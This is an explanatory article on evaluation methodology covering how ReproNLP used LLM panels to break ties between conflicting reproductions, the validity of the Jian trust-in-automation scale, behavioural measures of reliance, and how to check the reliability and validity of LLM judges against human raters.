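When two repetitions conflict, researchers can run a third to resolve the disagreement, but that costs money. In 2025, ReproNLP began using language models' judgements instead. The idea comes from *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations* (Huidrom and Belz, 2025), which studied three cases in which one repetition matched the original and the other did not. In one case, four raters had scored meeting summaries for Feng and colleagues. One repetition correlated with the original at 0.99 and the other at 0.01.

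Huidrom and Belz gave the human raters' instructions to eight language models, grouped into panels the same size as the human panels. The model panels mostly agreed with one another, with the original evaluation and with the same repetition of it. Huidrom and Belz recommend using such panels only if several different ones agree strongly with each other and with one set of human results, and disagree strongly with the other.

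They also offer possible explanations for the outliers. A near-zero correlation with every other evaluation could mean that a coding error matched scores to the wrong outputs, and a consistently negative correlation could mean that somebody reversed the signs. These explanations are the most useful part of the method because a lab can check its files for such mistakes.

The method is weaker as evidence about who was right. For the meeting summaries, each of the nine panels consisted of four models from a pool of six, so any two panels shared at least two models and were bound to agree to some extent. Much of the panels' agreement with the original also comes from one easy case, the summary written by a person. Their correlations with the original fall from 0.89–0.97 to between about 0.2 and 0.6 when that summary is excluded, although every panel still put the same AI system first.

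The 2025 round didn't fully apply the recommended conditions, because it reports only one set of model scores for each evaluation, so agreement between panels can't be checked. For the scientific definitions, the models found errors in 25, 35 and 85 percent of the three systems' outputs under the stricter rule, results much closer to the original than to the repetition. Belz and colleagues reasonably take this as favouring the original, but scientists who know the terms could settle the question properly. For Gu and colleagues' summaries, the models ranked MemSum ahead by 0.02 of a rank, too small a difference to support a conclusion. The result for Reif and colleagues was inconclusive.

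Language models can also share a bias, just as three raters can all favour long sentences. *LLMs instead of Human Judges* (2025) found that the models' reliability varies greatly with the property being rated. Belz and colleagues add that a repetition whose results differ from the models' ratings may be sound but have had unusual raters. Ratings from a third group of people would be better evidence than the models' ratings.

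### Repetitions of user studies

ReproHum offers little evidence about studies of people working with an AI system. Of the 28 experiments that Belz and colleagues examined in detail, 26 collected subjective judgements of outputs. User studies are also harder to repeat because they need a working system, whereas raters can score saved texts years later.

HCI seems to have no comparable programme for such studies, and Belz and colleagues expect the 2025 ReproNLP round to be the last. BlackboxNLP, an NLP workshop, has announced a reproducibility challenge for 2026, but it concentrates on baselines, datasets and model components rather than on repeating studies with new human participants.

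The 2026 paper closest to repeating a user study, *Beating the Style Detector*, reanalyzed the released logs of a study by Baumler and colleagues. That study measured how closely participants' writing resembled AI-generated text and other people's writing. All seven preregistered comparisons came out in the same direction as in the original paper. Some effect sizes changed because the original paper hadn't fully specified how to average the similarity scores. This kind of check takes few resources and can reveal errors in the analysis, but it can't show whether other people would behave the same way because it uses the same participants.

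## Whether a measure captures what it is named after

A repeated evaluation uses the same questionnaire as the original, so it can't show whether the questionnaire is about the right thing. To support the claim "this score measures trust in the AI", a team needs other kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it supports | Usual test |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | The items cover trust and little else | Compare the items with a definition, and ask experts and users how they read them |
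| Structural validity | The items form as many groups as the scoring assumes | Factor analysis |
| Convergent validity | The score rises with other signs of trust | Correlate it with another trust questionnaire |
| Discriminant validity | The score is not a measure of something else, such as mood | Correlate it with a measure of that other thing |
| Criterion validity | The score matches something outside the questionnaire | Compare scores for good and bad AI systems, or with later use |
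| Measurement invariance | The same score means the same trust in different groups | Fit one factor model to several groups |

The best test case is the twelve-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It is the most widely used questionnaire about trust in AI, and researchers have now examined it in most of these ways.

### From a definition to twelve items

Checking content validity requires a definition to compare the items with. According to Scharowski and Brühlmann, the most common definition of trust comes from Lee and See, who describe it as an attitude of expecting that an agent will help people reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed.

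Questionnaire items can depart from such a definition. One of the three parts of the questionnaire in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) asks whether people would trust generative AI tools more if the tools could explain how they work. Someone who already trusts AI completely may disagree, and a sceptic may strongly agree, so the items seem to measure a wish for transparency rather than trust. A three-factor model fitted the answers of 479 people much better than a one-factor model, but this doesn't show that the items measure trust, because factor analysis shows which answers go together, not what they are about.

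Jian and colleagues turned words that people associated with trust and distrust into statements. *Trust in Automation* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database, notes that they did not report how they did this, and that it is unclear whether anyone tested the statements. The first five items on the scale are negative, such as "The system is deceptive", and the next seven are positive, such as "I am confident in the system".

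The last item asks whether the user is familiar with the system, but people can know a system well without trusting it. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) found that this item correlated at only 0.33 to 0.39 with the rest of the scale, while every other item correlated at 0.46 or higher.

Whether a questionnaire measures trust also depends on the study it is used in, because trust, as Lee and See define it, requires having something to lose. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) reviewed 83 papers and found that participants often had nothing realistic at stake. A high score in such a study may only show that participants think the AI is competent.

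### One factor or two

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single dimension. Researchers who follow them reverse the scores on the five negative items and average all twelve. This is right only if one factor underlies all the items. Scharowski and Brühlmann tested this with confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers specify the factors in advance and check how well they reproduce the correlations between the items.

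Each of the 1,485 participants watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. One system behaved well and the other badly. The bad chatbot said the sky is brown, and the bad car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. Participants filled in the scale after each video, giving 2,970 completed questionnaires.

Twelve items have 66 correlations with one another. A one-factor model has to reproduce them from 12 loadings, which leaves 54 degrees of freedom. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust adds a single number, the correlation between the factors, and leaves 53. The chi-squared statistic (χ²) measures the total misfit, and that one extra number reduced it from 2,857 to 1,257. Because χ² grows with the sample, researchers usually judge fit by other indices:

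RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df of the model) / (χ² − df of a model in which no items correlate)

Here df is the degrees of freedom and N is the sample size. RMSEA measures misfit per degree of freedom, so lower is better. CFI is the share of the possible misfit that the model removes. SRMR is roughly the typical gap between the observed correlations and those the model predicts. Scharowski and Brühlmann used an estimation method that corrects for answers that are not normally distributed.

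| Index | Their criterion | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | Below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |
| CFI | At least 0.95 | 0.887 | 0.952 |
| SRMR | At most 0.08 | 0.085 | 0.051 |

The two-factor model is clearly better, but its RMSEA still misses the criterion by a wide margin, so something in the answers remains unexplained. The cause could be harmless, such as "dependable" and "reliable" being so close in meaning that people answer them almost identically. It could also be a third theme, which would matter for scoring. The indices don't show which explanation is right, but a list of the correlations that the model predicts worst would help.

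Trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70, partly because a video of a bad system lowers trust and raises distrust in nearly everyone. The published averages and standard deviations imply a correlation of only about −0.46 among people who saw the same video. Jian and colleagues had found −0.95 or stronger, but they asked people to rate words rather than a particular system, and two words can be opposites even if people have mixed feelings about a chatbot.

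Scharowski and Brühlmann acknowledge that wording is the main rival explanation for separate trust and distrust factors. All the trust items are worded positively and all the distrust items negatively, and mixed wording has produced artificial factors in questionnaires about usability and website aesthetics. They argue that theory supports a distinction between trust and distrust, and that the two scores relate differently to mood. Positive mood correlated at 0.41 with trust and −0.17 with distrust, while negative mood correlated at −0.32 with trust and 0.46 with distrust.

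The evidence from mood is weaker than it looks, because some people mark high numbers on whatever they are asked. This habit raises all four correlations, making the positive ones larger and moving the negative ones towards zero, which is the pattern in the data. A better test would add negatively worded items about trust, such as "I do not trust the AI". If people answered them like the other trust items, wording could not explain the two factors.

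### One score, two scores or three items

McGrath and colleagues made the opposite recommendation from similar results. They ran four online studies in which Americans read about AI systems with good or bad performance, or with high or low integrity. In the first study, the items again formed two groups, though the fourth item, about being wary of the system, belonged partly to both. In the second, the better of two two-factor models had a CFI of 0.96 and an RMSEA of 0.09, which is also above the 0.06 cutoff they cite. They did not report the fit of a one-factor model.

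McGrath and colleagues nevertheless averaged all twelve items, arguing that the high internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha was 0.94) suggests that the items measure something similar. But alpha can be high even when a questionnaire has two dimensions, as in the earlier example of accuracy and pleasantness. Scharowski and Brühlmann, whose data fitted one factor badly, reported an alpha of 0.94 for the trust items and 0.88 for the distrust items. Together with the correlation of −0.70, these figures imply an alpha of about 0.94 for all twelve items combined, which matches the value that McGrath and colleagues offer in support of a single score.

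They also cut the scale to three items for studies that measure trust repeatedly. Users rate their confidence in the assistant, its reliability and how far they can trust it, but no item covers distrust. All three were among the items that correlated best with the total score, a criterion that favours the positive items because there are more of them. The short version distinguished good from bad performance better than the full scale did, with a gap of 2.1 standard deviations against 1.6. Its alpha of 0.97 implies that the items correlate with one another at about 0.92, so using all three is close to asking the same question three times.

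Suppose the team behind the writing assistant adds a warning that suggestions may contain invented facts. Average distrust rises from 2.5 to 3.5 on the seven-point scale, and trust stays at 4.5. Separate scores show that the warning made users more wary without reducing their trust. If the team uses the combined score instead, it falls from 4.92 to 4.50, and the team reports a loss of trust. The three-item version shows no effect.

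Individual scores have the same problem. Scharowski and Brühlmann describe a user who relies on a chatbot for poems but always checks its scientific references, and another who has never used a chatbot and has no basis for trust or distrust. If the first user scores 6 on both trust and distrust, and the second scores 3 on trust and 1.8 on distrust, their combined scores are identical.

The choice between a combined score and separate scores hardly matters when comparing a sensible chatbot with one that says the sky is brown, because both separate scores move by more than two points. It can change the conclusion when testing warnings, explanations and other small changes to an interface. Separate scores are the better default, since anyone can calculate the combined score from them. But if the two factors turn out to come from the wording of the items, the combined score has an advantage,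 because reversing the negative items cancels out part of respondents' habit of marking high numbers.

### What the score goes with

Scharowski and Brühlmann also gave participants a questionnaire about situational trust, meaning trust that depends on the circumstances. *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)*, which introduced the driving version, presents situational trust as separable from general trust. The trust score correlated at 0.85 with the situational trust questionnaire, more strongly than with the other half of its own questionnaire. Error in the answers would keep the correlation below 1 even if the constructs were identical, so a value below 1 does not establish that the measures differ, though Scharowski and Brühlmann take it as a sign that they do.

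Some of the overlap again comes from the videos. Among people who saw the same video, the correlation is about 0.73. The study was also poorly suited to finding a difference, because participants knew each system only from one short video. People with months of experience might trust an assistant in general but not with today's task.

*The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) applied a stricter test of discriminant validity to another trust questionnaire. The test compares the correlation between two factors with how strongly each factor relates to its own items. In a three-factor model, benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.966, while the relation to their own items was typically 0.81 for one and 0.90 for the other. Because the two factors were closer to each other than to their items, the researchers dropped this model and kept one with two factors. Its RMSEA was 0.106,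 so by that index it fitted no better than the two-factor model of the Jian scale.

Measures with the same name can also give different results. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, compared the Jian trust scale with one by Chancey and colleagues, using data from 129 students in four flight-simulator experiments. The two scales were only weakly related, mainly because Jian's distrust items did not predict any part of Chancey's scale. In one experiment, a heavier workload lowered trust on Chancey's scale but not on Jian's. A paper that used only one of the scales would have reported its result as a finding about trust, even though the result depended on the scale.

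A failed prediction does not always count against a questionnaire. McGrath and colleagues expected scores to rise with people's general tendency to trust machines and with their tendency to trust other people. The first prediction mostly held for good systems. In the first study, the correlations ranged from 0.41 to 0.67 for good systems but were close to zero for bad ones. The second prediction mostly failed. The scale may be faulty, but it is at least as likely that trust in other people has little to do with trust in a diagnostic app.

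### Good systems, bad systems and different people

The comparison of good and bad systems is evidence of criterion validity. Average trust was 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one, and 4.10 for the good car and 2.06 for the bad one. These gaps are reassuring, but the test was easy, since a questionnaire about competence or liking would probably show similar gaps. Mood is less likely to explain the result, because the good chatbot raised positive mood by only 0.29 points on a five-point scale. That is about a third of a standard deviation, while the difference in trust was about two.

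McGrath and colleagues used a different criterion, which was whether people intended to follow the system's advice. Together with the other predictors, trust scores explained at least 70 percent of the variance in these intentions. But participants stated their intentions on the same form, just after the trust items, and for some items the correlation with intention reached 0.92. A correlation that high makes it doubtful that the two sets of questions measure different things. McGrath and colleagues recommend testing the scale against actual behaviour.

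*Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* found that the original scale is skewed towards positive ratings, so an average above the midpoint is weak evidence that users trust a system. The skew should matter little in a comparison between two groups that answer the same form.

Comparisons between groups of people need measurement invariance. Researchers usually test for it in three steps, checking whether the items form the same factors in each group, then whether the loadings are equal, and then whether people with the same level of the measured trait, such as trust, give the same answers to each item. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) presents a trust questionnaire that passed all three tests across genders. It passed the first two across nationalities, but people of different nationalities who trusted AI equally answered some items differently.

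If users in two countries trust AI equally, but those in one country answer a quarter of the items a full point higher, their average score will be 0.25 points higher. The researchers corrected for this by modeling the affected items differently in each group. Simply averaging the answers loses that correction.

The same issue arises between AI systems, because "reliable" may mean truthful for a chatbot and safe for a car. Scharowski and Brühlmann compared item statistics across the four videos before combining the data, and saw no major differences. This check is sensible but weaker than a formal test.

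### Reworded and borrowed questionnaires

Validity evidence applies to the specific items tested, the people who answered them, and the kind of system they were asked about. Changing the items puts some of that evidence in doubt. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which reviews altered versions of the Jian scale, warns that changing the components of a validated measure can easily make it invalid.

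Researchers often alter trust questionnaires. In the review by Vereschak and colleagues, 32 papers used a trust questionnaire with several questions, and 19 of these altered it. Eight used fewer questions, and eight did not say what they had changed. The review found no validation of any of the altered versions.

Replacing "the system" with "the AI" is probably the mildest change. Scharowski and Brühlmann tested the scale with similar wording, as did McGrath and colleagues, so a team that makes this change can cite them. But the name given to a technology can affect how people judge it, so average scores from the new wording may not be comparable with older ones. The problem is smaller within one experiment, because both groups read the same words.

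Dropping items is riskier because a team that keeps only the seven positive items has removed distrust from the questionnaire, but may still call the result "the validated scale" in its paper. The team can address this by printing the items it used and repeating the factor analysis. Scharowski and Brühlmann suggest that teams with too few participants for a factor analysis should share their data so that others can combine several studies.

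Researchers often use the System Usability Scale and the NASA Task Load Index unchanged and describe them as validated questionnaires. Readers then know that the questions weren't invented to suit the system being studied, and that they have worked for some people with some technology. The results are also easier to compare with those of other studies. But the scores may not mean the same thing for an AI system, and several of the questions give reason to doubt that they do.

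The usability scale includes the statement "I felt very confident using the system", and agreement raises the score. Confidence is usually a good sign with a spreadsheet, but users of an assistant that invents references in fluent prose may be confident because they have not noticed the errors. Another statement concerns inconsistency in the system, which one user may take to mean inconsistent menus and another to mean different answers to the same question. A simple chat box can therefore score highly for ease of use while its answers are wrong. The score would be correct as a measure of usability, but it would be a mistake to present it as evidence that the assistant is good.

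On the workload questionnaire, users rate how mentally demanding a task was and how successful they were in completing it. If the assistant wrote the text, users may rate the assistant's success or their own. Low mental demand may mean that the assistant took over tedious work, or that the user stopped checking it. A team can separate these explanations by also counting the errors that users missed. It can also check content validity by asking five or six people what they had in mind when they answered, which takes little effort and no statistics.

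### What people report and what they do

Trust is an attitude, so how often people accept advice measures it only indirectly. A nurse may follow a system she distrusts because the hospital requires it. Vereschak and colleagues therefore prefer the term "trust-related behavioral measures" for log data. But many studies measure trust to learn whether people will use AI well, and for that purpose a questionnaire is a poor substitute for observing what people do.

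Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2020 that people's ratings of trust and preference did not predict how well they made decisions with an AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, the 2026 review of 22 experiments, draws a similar conclusion from later work. Part of its argument is that a trust score describes a general impression, while using AI well depends on accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice case by case.

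Suppose two users each answer 50 yes/no questions with advice that is correct on 40 of them, and each follows the advice 40 times. One follows it only when it is correct and gets all 50 questions right. The other follows it on 32 questions where it is correct and 8 where it is wrong, and gets 34 right. Both have an acceptance rate of 80%, and their trust scores might also be the same.

Behavioural measures also need validation, because studies count the same behaviour differently. The review groups its experiments by three approaches. Ten use a "traditional" count, which compares only the AI's advice with the user's final answer. Another ten use an "appropriateness" count, which also includes what the user thought before seeing the advice. Two assess whether the AI's influence on the user was beneficial or harmful.

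| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Traditional count | Appropriateness count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted |

In the first row, the traditional count treats users as relying too much on the AI when they had already chosen the same wrong answer, although the advice may not have influenced them. The appropriateness count leaves out such cases and produces two rates: how often users who were wrong at first switch to correct advice, and how often users who were right at first keep their answer when the advice is wrong.

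This is a better measure of whether people can tell good advice from bad, but it requires them to answer before they see the advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 studies. Most real assistants show their output straight away. Answering first may make people think harder, and the review lists "cognitive forcing", which makes users think before they accept advice, among the interventions that helped. Over-reliance may therefore be worse in daily use than in these experiments. The participants were lay people in 20 of the 22 studies, and seven studies used a simulated AI.

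Both counts need a correct answer to compare with, and a writing assistant's suggestions seldom have one. A team could plant a few factual errors among the suggestions and count how many users accept them. This would measure reliance on false statements but provide little evidence of whether users accept dull prose too readily.

Attitudes may matter even when measured trust and reliance correlate weakly, because acceptance rates based on a few trials are noisy, and so are trust scores. If the reliabilities are 0.38 and 0.75, a true correlation of 0.5 will appear as about 0.27. The review does not calculate an overall correlation across its studies, so the strength of the true relationship remains unclear. This uncertainty matters less for a team's choice of measure than it seems to, because a claim that users rely on an assistant appropriately needs behavioural data in any case.

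### Evaluation as social-science measurement

Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, argue that such problems are typical of AI evaluation and that social scientists have useful tools for them. They distinguish four levels. For trust, the background concept is everything people mean by the word, the systematised concept is an explicit definition such as Lee and See's, the instrument is the questionnaire, and the measurement is one user's score. They argue that machine learning researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument.

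Within this framework, the dispute over the Jian scale is about the concept of trust. Scharowski and Brühlmann used almost the same items as McGrath and colleagues and found much the same two groups, but they disagree about whether distrust is part of trust or a separate attitude. Another factor analysis of the same twelve items is unlikely to settle that. In *Position*, a later version of the argument, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) say that separating the levels would also let people with other kinds of expertise join debates about concepts. Nurses, for instance, could say what trust in a diagnostic system should include without knowing any statistics.

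One objection to these tools is that they were made for people. Van der Wal and colleagues, who support using them, warn that measuring a property of a language model requires a "translation step", because someone has to decide what corresponds to a test-taker, which could be a model or one version of it after further training. Factor analysis also needs hundreds of test-takers, which are easy to find among people but not among models. The objection is weak for questionnaires that users fill in, since those test-takers are human.

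A more awkward objection is that social scientists often measure badly themselves. The suspicious surplus of alpha values at exactly 0.70 comes from psychology, and human factors researchers used the Jian scale for years with little validation. Wallach and colleagues also argue for the four levels without testing them, so nobody has shown that teams who follow them make better decisions about their systems. Still, writing down a definition before choosing the items takes little effort, and it would have exposed the problems with the familiarity item and the questions about explanations before anyone collected data.

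## Language models as raters

Many teams now have a language model rate outputs instead of people. The team behind the writing assistant could give a model its rating instructions and receive thousands of scores from 1 to 5 within the hour. Such an LLM judge is a rater, so it needs the same checks as people, although each check takes a new form:

| Check on people | Equivalent for an LLM judge | What stays fixed |
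|---|---|---|
| Test-retest or intra-rater agreement | Run the same prompt again | The model, the wording and the order of the answers |
| Parallel forms (two editions of one test) | Reword the prompt, or swap the order of two answers | The model |
| Inter-rater agreement | Use different models | The prompt and much of the training data |

### Running the same prompt again

A language model normally picks each word at random from the likely candidates, which is called sampling, so its scores can change from run to run. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, had three open models judge the same texts three times each. In one task (SummaC), the models decided whether summaries were factually consistent with their sources. In the other (MT-Bench), they chose the better of two chatbot conversations or called a tie. These are the values of Krippendorff's alpha across the three runs:

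| Judge | Summaries | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3 percent of the conversations.

Turning off sampling makes a model give the same text the same rating each time. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that this harms accuracy, but their evidence is weak. On the summaries, accuracy without sampling was 0.2 to 0.7 points below that of an average single run with sampling, which is within the normal variation between runs. Their advice to take a majority vote over several runs is better supported, since voting raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Turning off sampling also hides how close a decision was. A judge that gives a text 3 in 55 percent of runs and 4 in the rest will probably give it 3 every time once sampling is off.

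Later results are much better. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.93 across repeated runs for Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on both MT-Bench and another set of paired answers, JudgeBench. Newer models can't be the whole explanation, because the small Qwen 3 8B reached 0.992 on MT-Bench. Prompts and sampling settings probably matter too.

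Small variations still matter when systems score close together. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-4o mini judged 200 outputs per task ten times. The confidence intervals for the average scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide, but neighbouring systems in the ranking typically differed by about as much, so the benchmark's developers recommend reading the ranking as broad tiers. Clustered scores also make it hard to separate good answers from better ones. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that the scores of 12 judges clustered near the top of the scale.

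Some researchers treat repeated runs like the items of a questionnaire and calculate McDonald's omega. *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (2024) sets out the assumptions, which include that errors in different runs are unrelated. That assumption is doubtful when every run uses the same model. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), GPT-4.1-mini rated how far sellers in simulated markets coordinated, ten times for each of 500 rounds. Omega was 0.996, and the researchers concluded that judgements can be reliable without human raters. But if the model mistakes friendly messages for coordination, it will probably do so in all ten runs, and omega will count that mistake as part of the true score. The 0.996 is also the reliability of the ten runs combined, and the Spearman-Brown formula in reverse gives about 0.96 for a single run.

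*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that omega stayed high in several tests on images even when rewording the prompt changed the scores. This is probably because omega depends on correlations, which stay the same if one wording lowers every score equally.

### Answer order and a model's own output

When a judge compares two answers, the simplest change to the prompt is to swap their order. *Reliability without Validity* reports how often the swap changed the verdict. The last column below is an upper limit on how often two runs with the answers in the same order would differ, calculated from how often single runs departed from the judge's majority verdict.

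| Judge (on JudgeBench) | Krippendorff's alpha, repeated runs | Verdicts changed by swapping | Most that run-to-run noise could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.979 | 36.7% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.896 | 38.0% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.933 | 10.5% | 6.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.974 | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.978 | 2.0% | 2.2% |

Qwen 3 8B gave almost perfectly consistent verdicts when it judged the same pairs repeatedly in the same order, but more than a third of its verdicts depended on which answer came first. Repeated runs in the same order can't reveal this. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, noise alone could account for all the verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped, so there is no sign of an order effect on these pairs. A team using a weaker judge can run every pair in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as ties.

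Judges can contradict themselves in other ways. *TrustJudge* (2025) describes judges that gave one answer a lower score than another but preferred it in a direct comparison. Some preferences were also circular, a fault that Amidei's transitivity check tests for in human raters. While preparing *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of stress tests, researchers noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5's written reasoning often didn't match its score on one benchmark, and replaced it with Claude Opus 4.5 for that benchmark. Reading a few dozen explanations next to their scores would reveal such mismatches.

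A judge may also favour outputs from its own model family, and neither repeated runs nor swapped answers would show it. The team needs people's verdicts on the same pairs. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, published such data for another purpose:

| Preference | People (majority) | GPT-4 as judge | Claude 3 Sonnet as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 over GPT-3.5 (38 comparisons) | 53% | 74% | 45% |
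| Claude v1 over GPT-3.5 (36 comparisons) | 39% | 39% | 56% |

Each judge preferred its own developer's model more often than people did, by 21 and 17 points. The samples are small, and there are other explanations. Claude 3 Sonnet may have called fewer ties, since it also preferred GPT-3.5 to a weaker model in 90 percent of comparisons, against 79 percent for people. GPT-4's answers may have had merits that the people missed. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are poor evidence about current judges. A team can easily avoid the risk by choosing a judge from a developer whose models are not in the comparison.

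### Why agreement between models is weaker evidence

Suppose two judges label answers as safe or harmful, and each is right 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, they are both right on 64 percent of answers and both wrong on 4 percent, so they agree on 68 percent. If they tend to mislabel the same answers, with a correlation of 0.6 between their errors, they are both wrong on 13.6 percent and agree on 87 percent, although each judge is still right 80 percent of the time.

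| | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each judge | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement | 68% | 87% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Chance that a shared verdict is wrong | 6% | 16% |

The judges with correlated errors look far more reliable, but the verdicts they agree on are wrong nearly three times as often. Shared errors also reduce the benefit of a jury. If three judges are each right 80 percent of the time, their majority vote would be right 90 percent of the time if their errors were independent, but only 80 percent if they all made the same mistakes.

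People share errors too, as in the example of three raters who all favour long sentences, but models have more reasons to. Developers train them on much of the same text, and sometimes train one model on another's outputs. The DeepSeek judge in Haldar and Hockenmaier's experiment is a Qwen model trained further on answers from DeepSeek-R1, so it is hardly independent of Qwen 3. The model panels that ReproNLP used as tie-breakers have the same weakness.

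The correlation between judges' errors can be measured if the correct verdicts are known. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats this correlation and the accuracy gained by combining judges as separate parts of a judge's reliability. Its eight judges come from two model families, Qwen3 and MiniMax. A team choosing a jury would do better to look for models from different developers and then check whether they fail on different outputs.

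### Comparing a judge with people

The usual way to validate a judge is to have people rate a sample of outputs and calculate how well the judge agrees with them. Checking that the judge repeats its own ratings is no substitute, because a judge can be consistent and still disagree with people. Elangovan and colleagues had Claude 3 Sonnet rate the coherence of each summary 20 times. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.83 among its own ratings but 0.24 between its median rating and the experts' median. Mistral Large was less consistent with itself (0.78) but agreed better with the experts (0.49).

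A single figure for agreement with people can also mislead. In another task, Claude 3 Sonnet decided whether one sentence follows from another, and Elangovan and colleagues compared its usual label with the majority label of five people:

| Sentence pairs | Share of pairs | Krippendorff's alpha between people | Krippendorff's alpha between judge and majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
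| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Where all five people agreed, the judge gave a different label to 11 percent of pairs, and to 20 percent in a similar dataset. The judge looks as good as a person in the first row because it does better than a person on the pairs where people disagreed.

On disputed outputs, a rater needs no skill to agree with people more often than they agree with each other. If two people give different answers to a yes/no question, a coin toss always matches one of them. If they disagree on half of all outputs, they agree with each other 50 percent of the time, and the coin agrees with each of them just as often. The coin's lack of skill shows only on outputs where the people agree. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately for outputs with high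 and low human agreement.

The gap between 1.00 and 0.83 somewhat overstates the judge's weakness. The researchers selected pairs on which five people agreed, so the coefficient for those people had to be 1.00. A sixth person would also have labeled some pairs differently. A fairer comparison would use someone whose labels were not used to select the pairs.

For matters of taste, where no single rating is right, Elangovan and colleagues propose comparing the whole distribution of the judge's ratings with that of people's ratings. They group outputs by people's median rating and measure how much the two distributions differ within each group, with 0 meaning that they are identical. Plotting these groups showed that people gave more than 24 percent of summaries a median of 5 for coherence, while Mistral Large almost never gave a 5. The overall coefficient of 0.49 did not show this difference.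 The method can miss errors on individual outputs if they cancel out within a group, so it supplements the agreement figures rather than replacing them.

The result also depends on which people the team asks. On the summaries that Haldar and Hockenmaier analysed, Krippendorff's alpha between experts and crowdworkers never exceeded 0.247. No judge could agree closely with both groups, so validation against experts is weak evidence that a judge reflects the opinions of ordinary users.

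### The alternative annotator test

Even a careful agreement figure leaves open how much agreement is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this into a yes/no decision by asking whether the model represents a group of raters about as well as one of its own members does. The test has six steps:

1. At least three people and the model rate the same random sample, usually of 50 to 100 outputs.
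2. The team leaves out one person. For each output, it calculates how closely the model matches the remaining people, and how closely the left-out person does.
3. It counts the share of outputs on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. A t-test checks whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the lower cost of the model.
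5. The team repeats this for each person and corrects for having run several tests.
6. The model passes if it wins against at least half the people.

Suppose the model matches the others better than the left-out person does on 15 of 100 outputs, the person does better on 20, and they tie on 65. The model then does at least as well as the person on 80 percent of outputs, and the person does at least as well as the model on 85 percent. The model wins the comparison with an allowance of 0.2 (p = 0.007) but not with an allowance of 0.1 (p = 0.20).

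The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of ε. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts, because experts cost more and are more reliable. This makes economic sense, but it makes the test most lenient when a team is replacing its best raters. In their experiments, nearly every model passed when ε was above 0.3 and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. A team should choose ε before it sees the data.

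Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. With the right prompt, at least one model passed on nine of them, but results varied within datasets. On images of skin lesions, all the models that could process images passed on features of colour but had trouble with shape. In ratings of emotional support for queer teenagers, all models passed on sensitivity, and all failed on four of the ten qualities.

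The test assumes that the group's collective opinion is the right standard. A model that always gave the majority label would get the best possible result, so the test favours judges that never express a minority view. The test also becomes too easy if the human raters are poor, so Calderon and colleagues want teams to report inter-rater agreement as well. Uneven ratings also cause difficulty. On one set of summaries, 89 percent of the human scores for factual consistency were 5s. A small Mistral model that also gave mostly 5s did best on the test's overall measure for that dataset, although its correlation with the human scores was only 0.12.

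Many datasets don't meet the requirement that the same people rate every output. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by replacing one human rating of each output with the model's and checking whether agreement within the panel falls. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. For example, if Krippendorff's alpha between people is 0.60, the mixed panel's alpha must stay above 0.56. The test repeatedly resamples the data to check whether it does so reliably.

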